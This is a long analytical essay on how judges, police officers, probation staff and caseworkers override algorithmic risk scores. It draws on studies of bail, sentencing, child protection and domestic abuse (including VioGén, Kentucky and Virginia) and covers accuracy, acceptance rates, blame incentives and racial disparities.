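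Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the scores sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high risk scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail seems to have changed very few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that the rest would do the same thing whatever the commissioner decided. If that is right, even perfect overrides could have prevented very little crime, though they could still have spared people from having to find $500 when bail made no difference.

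### Probation and prison staff

Probation officers and prison staff override risk levels less often than bail judges do, and nearly always to raise them. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith studied a risk scale that Ontario uses for people serving sentences. Staff overrode it in 15.4 per cent of cases, and 94.1 per cent of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less accurately than the original ones.

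In a study of American federal probation, *Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues found that overrides did not make predictions more accurate. People whom officers had moved to a higher risk level were later arrested at rates closer to those of their original level.

Overrides that raise the risk level of a minority of people can make a whole scale less accurate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people on probation are rated high risk, and half of them reoffend, while 15 per cent of the other 800 do. Officers then move 100 people up to high risk. If they choose no better than chance, 15 of the 100 will reoffend. The high group now has 300 members, of whom 115 reoffend, so its rate falls from 50 to 38 per cent, while the lower group's rate stays at 15 per cent. If the officers had instead found 100 people with a 50 per cent risk, the high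 group's rate would have stayed at 50 per cent and the lower group's would have fallen to 10 per cent.

Overrides for sex offenders account for much of the loss in accuracy. A summary by MHS, *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, mentions override rates as high as 74 per cent for sexual offenders and 41 per cent for others. MHS sells risk assessments and has an interest in telling customers to trust the score, but the Canadian and federal results support the same conclusion. Clinicians' adjustments to the Static-99, a scale for sexual reoffending, also made predictions worse, according to *Utilization and Implications of the Static-99 in Practice* (2012). That comparison included only 30 overrides, too few to be strong evidence alone.

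Staff may raise a sex offender's risk level because they believe that a new offence is unlikely but would be terrible, and so want closer supervision. Counting arrests is then an unfair test of their decision but a fair test of the label, since the next official who reads "high risk" in the file will think the person is likely to reoffend. Many overrides also come from rules rather than the officer's own view of the case, even among those that federal probation records as discretionary. A loss of accuracy may therefore result from an agency's poor choice of mandatory categories, and not be a good measure of officers' judgement.

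Selective labels are less of a problem here than in bail, because most people on probation remain free to reoffend whatever level they are assigned. But closer supervision might still prevent some offences, which would make a correct upward override look mistaken, or uncover offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would make a mistaken one look correct. Even so, the record is not encouraging, because agencies that let staff override usually expect better predictions, and these studies found worse ones.

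### Child protection

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, did better. They see a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a software fault fed some wrong inputs into the tool, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the evaluation that Green cites, and were able to work out afterwards what each score should have been.

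Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they could see the caller's allegations and the family's records, which would often have conflicted with a wrong score.

This method largely avoids the selective labels problem, because it compares the workers' decisions with a corrected score rather than with what later happened to the child. But the corrected score is still only an estimate. The study shows that people can resist a tool when its data is faulty, but not that they improve on the same tool when it is working properly, which is what the bail judges were mostly trying to do.

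*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, comes closer to measuring an outcome that matters. Child protection workers saw a risk score for randomly chosen reports, and the children in those reports later had fewer hospital visits for injuries than the other children. The design resembles that of the Wisconsin experiment, but the result was much better. One likely reason is that an investigation can remove a child from danger or bring help to the family, while $500 bail seems to change very little. However, the experiment tested access to a score, not overrides. Workers may have helped children by departing from the score wisely, by following it, or by thinking harder about the case because they had seen a score.

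### British police and domestic abuse

In England and Wales, police assess the risk in domestic abuse cases with a 28-item questionnaire called DASH. Unlike VioGén, DASH does not calculate a risk level, so the officer rates the case as standard, medium or high risk based on the answers and their own judgement. Victims in high-risk cases receive protective services.

The officers' ratings were barely more accurate than guesses. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) used about 154,000 incidents between men and women who were current or former partners, recorded by Greater Manchester Police from 2014 to 2019. Grogger counted a high-risk rating as correct if the case led to another call for serious violence or a sexual offence within 12 months. A common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a prediction ranks a random dangerous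 case above a random safe one, with ties counting as half. The officers scored 0.515, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Officers had also failed to give a high-risk rating in 88.8 per cent of the cases that ended in another serious attack. A briefing by CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the same proportion. It reports 1,917 repeat attacks among 16,203 cases, and officers had rated only 215 of the 1,917 as high risk.

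These two figures also reveal how much a high rating was worth as evidence. Grogger calculated the AUC from a simple split between high and not high, in which case it equals

(1 + share of dangerous cases rated high − share of safe cases rated high) / 2.

Officers gave a high rating to 11.2 per cent of the dangerous cases, and the AUC of 0.515 implies that they also gave one to about 8.2 per cent of the safe cases. A high rating, which should indicate grave danger, was therefore only about 1.4 times as common among victims who were in danger as among those who were not (the likelihood ratio).

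If protection prevented the attacks that officers predicted, their correct warnings would look like mistakes. Grogger tested this and found that the protective services had almost no effect on later violence, whereas charging the suspect reduced it by about 40 per cent. Protection can therefore have hidden few correct warnings. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, then estimated what would have happened without the intervention. Even after this correction, the officers' predictions were poor, and in some cases worse than chance. The correction assumes that the recorded facts capture everything important about why one victim received protection and another did not, which Grogger calls a strong assumption. The method used for bail judges was not available because police forces do not assign officers to incidents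 at random.

Officers sensibly worried about striking facts such as an injury or a threat to kill, but they overestimated how much these facts raised the risk of another serious attack. They also overlooked the perpetrator's alcohol or drug problems, which did predict more violence. Such problems are present in nearly 40 per cent of incidents, and Grogger suggests that officers ignore them because they are so common.

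The 2026 paper's most important finding for overrides is that the more skilled officers improved their predictions by using information that is not on the questionnaire, while the less skilled used it in ways that made theirs worse. The bail judges showed the same pattern, in a different country and a different kind of case.

The British officers were working from a questionnaire, not overriding a model, so their results are not evidence against overriding a good model. The researchers call the questionnaire flawed, and nearly half of its items pointed in the wrong direction once the other facts were taken into account. A statistical model can do somewhat better with the same answers, reaching an AUC of up to 0.60, and one that uses police records reaches up to 0.64. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic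 Abuse Cases*, found that once a model has two years of criminal history, adding the questionnaire barely improves it.

An AUC of 0.64 is a real but modest improvement on 0.515. CEP makes the models sound more impressive by saying that they could identify up to 1,234 of the repeat attacks that officers had missed. But the researchers had set the models to count a missed attack as 5, 10 or 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That setting makes a model flag many more people, and an officer who weighed the errors the same way would also flag many more.

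These results are a warning for Spain, where officers may raise a woman's VioGén level. In the earlier example of 100 raised cases, a random choice reached 5 women in danger and skilled officers reached 20. Officers with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 would reach about 7. Under the 19-to-1 weighting, reaching those 7 would not justify raising the other 93 if protection stops half of the attacks. Spanish officers may well do better, because they have a different form and more time to gather information. None of these studies tested officers who raise the rating given by a working domestic violence model.

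### Why the results differ

People rarely improve on a good tool by reconsidering the facts it has already used. In the mid-Atlantic city, both groups of judges did slightly worse than the tool when they relied on its list of facts. Patrick Hemmer and colleagues (2021) found a similar difficulty outside the courts. In 53 studies that measured people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together, the combination did best in only 16.

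Extra information can help officials make better decisions, but it doesn't always. Allegheny's workers had family records that contradicted a faulty score. The skilled judges had notes about mental illness and threats to witnesses, but the less skilled judges had the same notes and did worse with them than they would have done without them. Giving every official more information could therefore improve some officials' decisions and worsen others', so an agency that adds information should also say which parts have proved useful.

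Whether overrides improve accuracy also depends on how good the tool is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A weak tool leaves officials more errors to correct, but many of those errors may be impossible for anybody to predict. In the mid-Atlantic city, the simple scores performed nearly as well as a modern machine-learning model trained on the same facts. This suggests that the scores already captured most of the predictive information in those facts, and that officials would need a different kind of fact to justify departing from the scores. In Dane County, the scores hardly separated people who came to court from those who did not, so a commissioner lost little accuracy by ignoring them.

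Practice improves people's decisions only if they find out how those decisions turned out. British officers receive little training in risk assessment and hardly any feedback. Judges get skewed feedback, because they hear about terrible crimes committed by people they released but not about people they detained needlessly. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which released defendants misbehaved and which known facts about them the tool had left out. This would help, but it would still cover only the people judges released.

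An agency that wanted to let only its best officials override the tool would struggle to identify them. Skill did seem to last, since judges who did worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do worse in the second half as well. But even with about 610 cases per judge on average, the researchers considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. If a police officer raises a dozen ratings a year, it would take decades before an agency could tell good judgement from luck. The agency might learn more by pooling overrides that cite the same reason, such as a specific threat or a missing telephone number, and checking which reasons tend to accompany correct overrides.

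## Do people override when the model is wrong?

Officials who make a good model's predictions worse on average might still catch its most serious mistakes, which is the main thing the public expects of human review. Agencies rarely publish how many errors their staff catch. The usual figure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that officials leave unchanged. Critics often treat a high rate as proof that nobody is checking.

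### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong in ways a careful official could discover. Two offices each override 50 of the 1,000, so both accept 95 per cent.

| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 60 | 140 |

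If neither office had overridden anything, each would have made 100 wrong decisions. Overrides reduce that number to 60 in the careful office and raise it to 140 in the careless one, which overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, as it would if it picked cases at random. Nobody can tell the two offices apart without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

An acceptance rate limits how many errors officials can have corrected. If a tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and officials change only one result, at least 19 errors remain. But this calculation requires an estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

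Even the careful office fails to correct 55 errors. Its officials may have had evidence against the recommendation but not looked at it, or given it too little weight, which would be automation bias. They may also have had no such evidence, in which case more vigilance would not have helped. Or they may have noticed the mistake but not overridden the recommendation because doing so seemed risky for them.

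People can also trust a model too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments on "algorithm aversion", in which people discounted a model's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still predicted better than the human alternative.

### Spain's 95 per cent and Poland's job centres

The best-known acceptance rate comes from Spain, where police reportedly keep VioGén's calculated risk level in 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) attributes the figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' external audit, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, identifies the study's author as Zurita Bayona, whose doctoral thesis at the Autonomous University of Madrid was on predicting risk in violence against women.

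The figure is therefore at least twelve years old, and the system has changed a great deal since. In March 2019 the police began using a form that also calculates the risk of lethal violence and can raise the risk level automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled, according to the psychologist in charge of VioGén. A new version of the whole system, VioGén-2, followed in October 2024 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). No newer acceptance rate seems to be public, so people outside the police can't tell how often officers raise the level today.

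Eticas also restates the figure as 95 per cent of officers choosing not to change the score, which is a different claim. If every officer changed 5 ratings out of 100, 95 per cent of ratings would be unchanged, but every officer would have changed some. Eticas concludes that officers are handing over their judgement to the system, which may be true, but the acceptance rate cannot establish it.

Spain's ban on lowering the automatic level makes the acceptance rate even harder to interpret. If the ban already applied when Zurita Bayona collected the data, some of the 95 per cent were cases in which the officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it. For example, out of 1,000 ratings, officers might think 50 too low and 100 too high. They would raise the 50 and leave the 100, so the acceptance rate would be 95 per cent even though they agreed with only 85 per cent of the ratings.

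VioGén makes mistakes that officers could in principle correct. A 2017 study by its own team, reported by AlgorithmWatch, put its AUC between 0.658 and 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5. With accuracy in that range, officers who accept nearly every rating will accept many that turn out to be wrong. It is harder to know how many of those ratings looked wrong at the time.

One risk rating that arguably should have been overridden was in the case of Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón. In February 2018 she reported her husband's threats to the police. She had recorded him saying that they would all end up dead and that he would go to jail. He had also slapped their six-year-old daughter and smashed the younger girl's buggy. The police rated the risk as low, and a judge refused to stop him from seeing the children, partly because of that rating. Seven months later he killed both girls and then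 himself.

According to Itziar P.'s lawyer, VioGén's forms did not properly cover the danger to children until after this case. The judge was deciding whether the girls would be safe with their father, but the rating estimated the risk of further violence against their mother, so even an accurate rating could have misled the court. To catch this kind of error, an official has to know what the tool was built to estimate, which is hard for someone who sees only the word "low".

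Officers also get little chance to learn from fatal mistakes. The head of VioGén estimates that about one woman in 10,000 is killed after reporting violence. An officer who assessed 50 new women a year would see such a case once every 200 years on average. But hundreds of low ratings will seem to have been right, including some the officer should have questioned. Officers may also become less willing to question the score as their workload grows, according to a suggestion cited by Eticas.

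In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. The government abandoned the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018.

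As with VioGén, we can't tell from the Polish rate how many profiles were wrong. But clerks could have corrected every error only if the questionnaire had profiled 99 in every 100 people correctly. It is very hard to believe that a short questionnaire could be that accurate about something as complicated as a person's prospects of finding work.

### Experiments with worse and better advice

To measure whether people catch errors, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong. The software fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool produced wrong scores, and hotline workers did resist them. Experiments that create errors deliberately have had less encouraging results.

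Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use the algorithm but made the resulting decisions less accurate. The participants did worse than the careless office in the table, which overrode wrong recommendations as often as right ones. But they were not officials with a case file, and somebody who knows nothing about a case except the recommendation has little chance of noticing that it is far off.

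In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany made decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed the advice as readily when the system discriminated as when it was fair.

Discrimination is especially hard for a reviewer to catch because it may not be visible in any single case. Suppose a system rejects 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 equally qualified men. Each rejected woman's file will contain some plausible reason for turning her down. A reviewer who sees ten files a week and never sees the totals could examine each file carefully and still miss the pattern.

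Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment at a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

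Officers do not appear to have simply followed the score. About 4.4 per cent of applicants whose officers happened to see the higher of their two scores were admitted, compared with 4.0 per cent of those whose officers saw the lower one. That difference could easily be chance, and it did not grow steadily as the two models disagreed more.

The university's officers clearly did not just follow the score, but the experiment does not rule out a meaningful influence. Its margin of error allows for an effect of about one percentage point, which would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter when only 4 per cent succeed. The two models' scores also differed by only about 1.5 points on average, so most officers saw a score close to the one the other model would have given.

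The result also has two possible explanations, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Admissions officers may have largely ignored the score, or they may have taken it seriously without caring whether it was a 6 or a 7. Officials who ignore a tool avoid its errors but gain nothing when it is right. The admissions officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the score came with no instruction to admit or reject anyone. Their position was very different from that of a police officer facing a risk level that triggers fixed duties.

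### What a mistake costs the judge

A recommendation can influence officials even when it adds no information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows this with about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. In June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail ("lenient" bail) for defendants with low and moderate risk scores. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level by telephone, and the state did not change how it calculated that level.

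To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. If recommendations matter only because they convey a prediction, judges who already knew the risk level should have kept deciding as they had before.

Albright estimated the effect of a recommendation on judges' bail decisions by comparing defendants who scored 13, just below the cut-off for high risk, with those who scored 14. Before the recommendation was introduced, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to give lenient bail to defendants who scored 13, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points, so the recommendation added an estimated 6.2 points. Only 16 per cent of defendants who scored 14 received lenient bail, so this was a relative increase of nearly 40 per cent.

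This estimate could be too high, because the new law also required judges to consider the risk level, and some may have ignored it before. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they had not, she estimates that the recommendation itself had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent for these marginal cases.

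A second check used people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright turns the idea of shared blame into a simple model, in which a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. Let m be the chance of misconduct after lenient bail and C_m the blame the judge would suffer for it. Let d be the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge demands money, and C_d what that costs the judge. The judge chooses lenient bail when

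m × C_m < d × C_d.

Suppose m is 20 per cent, C_m is 10, d is 50 per cent and C_d is 3. Lenient bail then has an expected cost of 2 and money bail a cost of 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature recommends lenient bail, a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame. If that reduces C_m to 6, the expected cost of lenient bail falls to 1.2, and the judge chooses it even though the defendant's risk has not changed.

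A recommendation to detain would instead raise C_m, the blame for a mistake, for a judge who released the defendant anyway. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed people, partly because the bail was inconsistent with his risk assessment. Fear of blame may also help explain why American immigration officers almost never rejected their tool's recommendations to detain.

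The Kentucky data fit this theory but do not measure blame directly. Some judges may have changed their decisions because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because giving even a brief reason was a nuisance. Unlike automation bias, none of these explanations requires judges to believe that the tool's recommendation is better than their own judgment. Warning judges that the tool can be wrong would do little for those who already know this and worry about press coverage.

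Kentucky also shows that an acceptance rate is a poor measure of influence. Across low and moderate scores, the share of cases ending in lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent to about 46 per cent. Judges were therefore still rejecting more than half of the recommendations, even though the new policy had changed roughly one decision in seven. Many of the cases where they followed the recommendation would have ended in lenient bail anyway.

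Judges made some of those rejections for reasons other than correcting an error. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching judges' earlier practice would have limited recommendations of lenient bail to scores below 4. The state set the cut-off at 14 because it wanted more people released. A judge who demanded money from a defendant with a score of 8 might have agreed with the prediction but disagreed with the policy.

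### Caseworkers who explain the score away

Child protection staff in Douglas County, Colorado, had nearly the opposite problem. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided whether to investigate. Some teams were randomly shown a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years.

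The teams discussed the family's history and the new report, and looked at the score only after reaching a provisional view. When the score matched their view, they welcomed it and moved on. The researchers saw no case in which caseworkers questioned a score that matched their decision. The tool and the team could therefore have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

Scores in the middle of the range got little attention. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed, from under 5 per cent for scores below 9 to 35 per cent for a score of 20. The teams could have agreed to investigate above a certain percentage, but they discussed only the score.

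When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they looked for faults in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old history or to a parent's drinking, and that it didn't take account of the current report. They were right about the current report, and its omission meant that a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a very low score. A team that investigated anyway was using the kind of information that can justify an override.

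Caseworkers' other explanations for the scores were guesses. They assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. Guesses like this can make almost any score easy to dismiss. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, but little of it covered how the scores worked, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both times towards more protection. One team had been about to drop a report of physical abuse but decided to investigate after seeing a score of 16. Another team, after seeing a score of 20, alerted colleagues who were already looking into the family. Across the transcripts, the score had no detectable relationship with whether a team chose to investigate.

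The study did not follow the children, so it cannot show whether the caseworkers or the tool was right, or whether the caseworkers trusted the tool too little. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more thorough than usual. In the transcripts, they questioned the tool only when it disagreed with them. This is a poor way to find the tool's errors or their own, and it differs from the failure of scrutiny that critics of automation usually fear.

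A larger trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had a different result. It followed 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but hardly changed what they did for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

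So scores can change decisions in child protection, probably for the better, although some of the fall in reports may be because children in foster care are no longer at home to be harmed there. Timing is one plausible reason for the difference between the two counties. Northampton's supervisors had the score with the rest of the file, while the Douglas County teams saw it after they had already committed themselves in front of their colleagues. The counties also used scores at different stages, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

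### A low score in a Basque courtroom

Judges in the Basque Country may get very little help in interpreting a partner-violence score. Since 2009 the regional police have used their own 20-item scale, instead of VioGén, to assess whether a man is likely to seriously injure or kill his partner. They send the result to court with their report. Some judges have only an hour to decide on protective measures.

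In 2018 a woman reported her former husband, and the scale rated the risk as low. He had been stalking her and her daughter, walking around their home and ringing the entryphone, but none of the scale's 20 items covered this. The judge who read the file thought the risk was high, and later said the low rating had made no sense to him. He had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what such scores were based on.

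This judge was ready to disagree with the tool, but others might not be, especially if a defence lawyer points out that the police themselves consider the man low risk. The score can also hide how little the police knew. A revised version of the scale replaces missing answers with an average, and the judge is not told which answers were missing.

A judge would probably find the low rating easier to set aside after seeing the designers' figures. They built the scale from data on 1,081 men whom women had reported to the police, 269 of them for severe violence. At the recommended cut-off, the scale identified only 129 of the 269 severe cases. The other 140 fell below the cut-off, along with about 661 of the 812 less violent men. Severe cases made up 25 per cent of the whole group and still 17 per cent of the men below the cut-off.

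These figures describe past violence, so they don't measure the risk of a future attack, but they do show that a low score is weak evidence of safety. A judge who understood this would need much less reason to override the score than one who took "low" to mean that the woman was in hardly any danger. The form that reaches the court doesn't explain which reading of "low" is right.

### Too much deference and too little

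Officials are most likely to accept a wrong recommendation when they have nothing to compare it with. The Polish clerks had little time to form their own view, and a reviewer who looks at one job application cannot see discrimination that shows only across a hundred. Telling them to be more careful will help little. They need time, an independent source of facts, or totals from many cases, depending on the kind of error they are supposed to catch.

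Officials also defer too much when a recommendation protects them but not the person at risk. A police officer who accepts a low risk rating avoids extra work and can blame the tool if the woman being assessed is attacked, so the officer has reason to accept the rating even without much faith in the algorithm.

The same incentives can produce too little deference when a tool recommends release. Kentucky's judges could share the blame with the legislature, yet they still required money bail from most defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it. If the scores were sound, many of those defendants were not high-risk. An agency's staff could therefore rarely question recommendations to detain but often reject recommendations to release, and neither pattern would be visible in the overall acceptance rate.

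Officials are also likely to defer too little where they can dismiss a score without giving a reason that a colleague could check. In Douglas County, "probably because of the alcohol" was enough to dismiss one. Knowing the tool better would have strengthened some of these dismissals and exposed others as mistakes. For example, a caseworker who knew that the tool did not use the current report could have confidently cited a new injury, while knowing that it never used criminal records would have ruled out blaming the score on one.

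Evidence from Douglas County complicates the proposal to have officials record their own view before they see the recommendation. Teams there worked in roughly this order and then defended their first view against nearly every score that contradicted it. For an officer assessing the risk from a violent partner, the order could help when the officer is alarmed and the tool rates the risk as low, because the alarm is already on record. It could do harm when the officer has written that the man seems harmless and the tool rates the risk as high.

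## Are overrides applied consistently and fairly?

In Douglas County, caseworkers could dismiss a risk score based on a guess about how the tool worked. If nobody checks officials' reasons for overriding, one official may override a score that another would follow. Someone who fares worse than another person with the same score has an obvious complaint, but whether it is justified depends on why the results differ.

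### Three kinds of inconsistency

Overrides can be inconsistent between officials, over time, or between groups. Suppose a tool recommends release for a man charged with shoplifting who has one earlier conviction. Judge Adams might release him when Judge Brown would have jailed him. Adams might release him in March but jail an identical defendant in October. Judges might also release most white defendants with his score but fewer Black defendants with the same score.

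Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, use that word for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Noise is different from bias, which moves judgements in one direction. Ten judges who all jail slightly too many people share a bias. If five jail too many and five too few, their average may be exactly right, but each defendant's liberty still depends on which judge is sitting. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use "noise" more narrowly, for irrelevant influences such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. These are among the causes of the variation that Kahneman and his co-authors describe.)

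Override rates are a poor measure of noise, because two judges can override equally often but in different cases. Suppose Adams and Brown would each override the tool for 20 of the same 100 defendants, with only 5 in common. Each judge would override for 15 people whom the other would not, so 30 of the 100 would get a different result in the other courtroom. Kahneman and his co-authors call this "pattern noise", and use "level noise" for differences in overall severity. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have had plenty of pattern noise, since the skilled and less skilled judges overrode about equally often but reacted to different facts.

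Two people with the same facts may reach the judge with different scores, or with none. Pretrial officers in one part of Virginia told Riley they suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid having to arrange it. Without an interview there is no score, and a judge may hold the missing score against the defendant. A pretrial manager in a rural county complained that her state let each jurisdiction enter data in whatever way made most sense locally. Studies that compare people with the same score don't capture these differences.

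### Why unequal override rates can mislead

Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B as low risk. Ten of those in group A and 20 in group B have threatened a witness, which the tool does not record. A judge who jails exactly the defendants who made threats will override the tool for 10 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. The judge applied the same rule to everyone, but will look twice as harsh towards group B to a researcher who has only the scores.

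Equal rates can hide unfairness in the same way. If the judge jailed 15 people from each group, at least five people in group A would be jailed without having made threats, and at least five in group B who had made threats would go free.

A hidden fact must also be a good reason for the override. The less skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city were reluctant to release people without a telephone number, though not having one predicted very little. If fewer people in one group have telephones, a judge who applies this rule evenly will jail more people from that group for almost no benefit.

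The same score can also correspond to different risks in different groups. If 10 per cent of people with a score of 4 reoffend in one group and 15 per cent in another, a judge who treats the second group more strictly may be correcting the tool. But if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have longer arrest records and higher scores than equally dangerous people elsewhere, and a fair correction would lower their scores.

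### Bail in Kentucky

Albright's 2019 paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations of release without money bail more often for Black defendants with moderate risk scores than for similar white defendants, a result The Intercept reported in 2020. Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* responded by calling for more research, better education for judges and perhaps a complete overhaul of the algorithm.

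A 2024 draft of Albright's later paper suggests that neither changing the algorithm nor training individual judges would have addressed the main cause of the racial gap in lenient bail. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail about equally often. Afterwards, white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to receive it. After adjusting for other differences between cases, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

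This gap is unlikely to come from facts that judges knew but the scores missed. If judges had known something that made Black defendants riskier than their scores indicated, they would probably have treated them more strictly before the law took effect as well. There was also no consistent gap among defendants with high scores, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Albright then checked whether individual judges were treating Black and white defendants differently. Once she accounted for differences in how judges responded to the recommendation, the racial gap shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between judges. Fewer than 5 per cent of defendants are Black in more than half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30 per cent are in a handful of others. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the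 recommendation.

An invented example shows how judges who treat everyone in their own courtroom alike can still produce a racial gap across a state.

| | Lenient bail rate | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural court | 50% | 450 of 900 | 25 of 50 |
| City court | 30% | 90 of 300 | 45 of 150 |
| Both courts | | 540 of 1,200 (45%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

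Neither court favours anybody by race, but Black defendants are 10 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail because most of them appear in the city court, which is stricter. Inconsistency between officials has therefore led to a racial disparity. A Black defendant in the city may still feel unfairly treated, even though his judge is just as strict with white people.

In Kentucky, judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. The average response was about 15 points, and it was about 4 points smaller for a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection if a release went wrong. That is plausible but uncertain, because such places also differ in other ways. When she took account of whether a county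 was rural, the link between the share of Black defendants and judges' responses was no longer statistically significant. The 2025 version of Albright's paper has no section on race.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using a risk tool in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies such as drug offences, fraud and larceny. The tool recommends diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison, for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted only 44 per cent of the people recommended for diversion, and 16 per cent of those who were not.

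Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines. The tool rates young people as higher risk because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as less to blame.

These overrides partly protected young people from the tool. Its introduction made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people.

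Judges' leniency towards young defendants is unequal treatment, but they departed from the tool in a consistent direction and for a reason they could have given in open court. People who think sentences should depend only on the risk of reoffending will call this leniency a bias, while those who think blame should also count will see it as correcting a tool that measures only risk.

The treatment of Black defendants is much harder to defend. In figures from Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), Black defendants' sentences were about 12 per cent longer than those of other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. (Young defendants' sentences were about 23 per cent shorter on the same comparison.) Without holding the judge constant, the racial gap was about 15 per cent, so differences between judges explain only a small part of it, whereas in Kentucky they explained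 most of the racial gap there.

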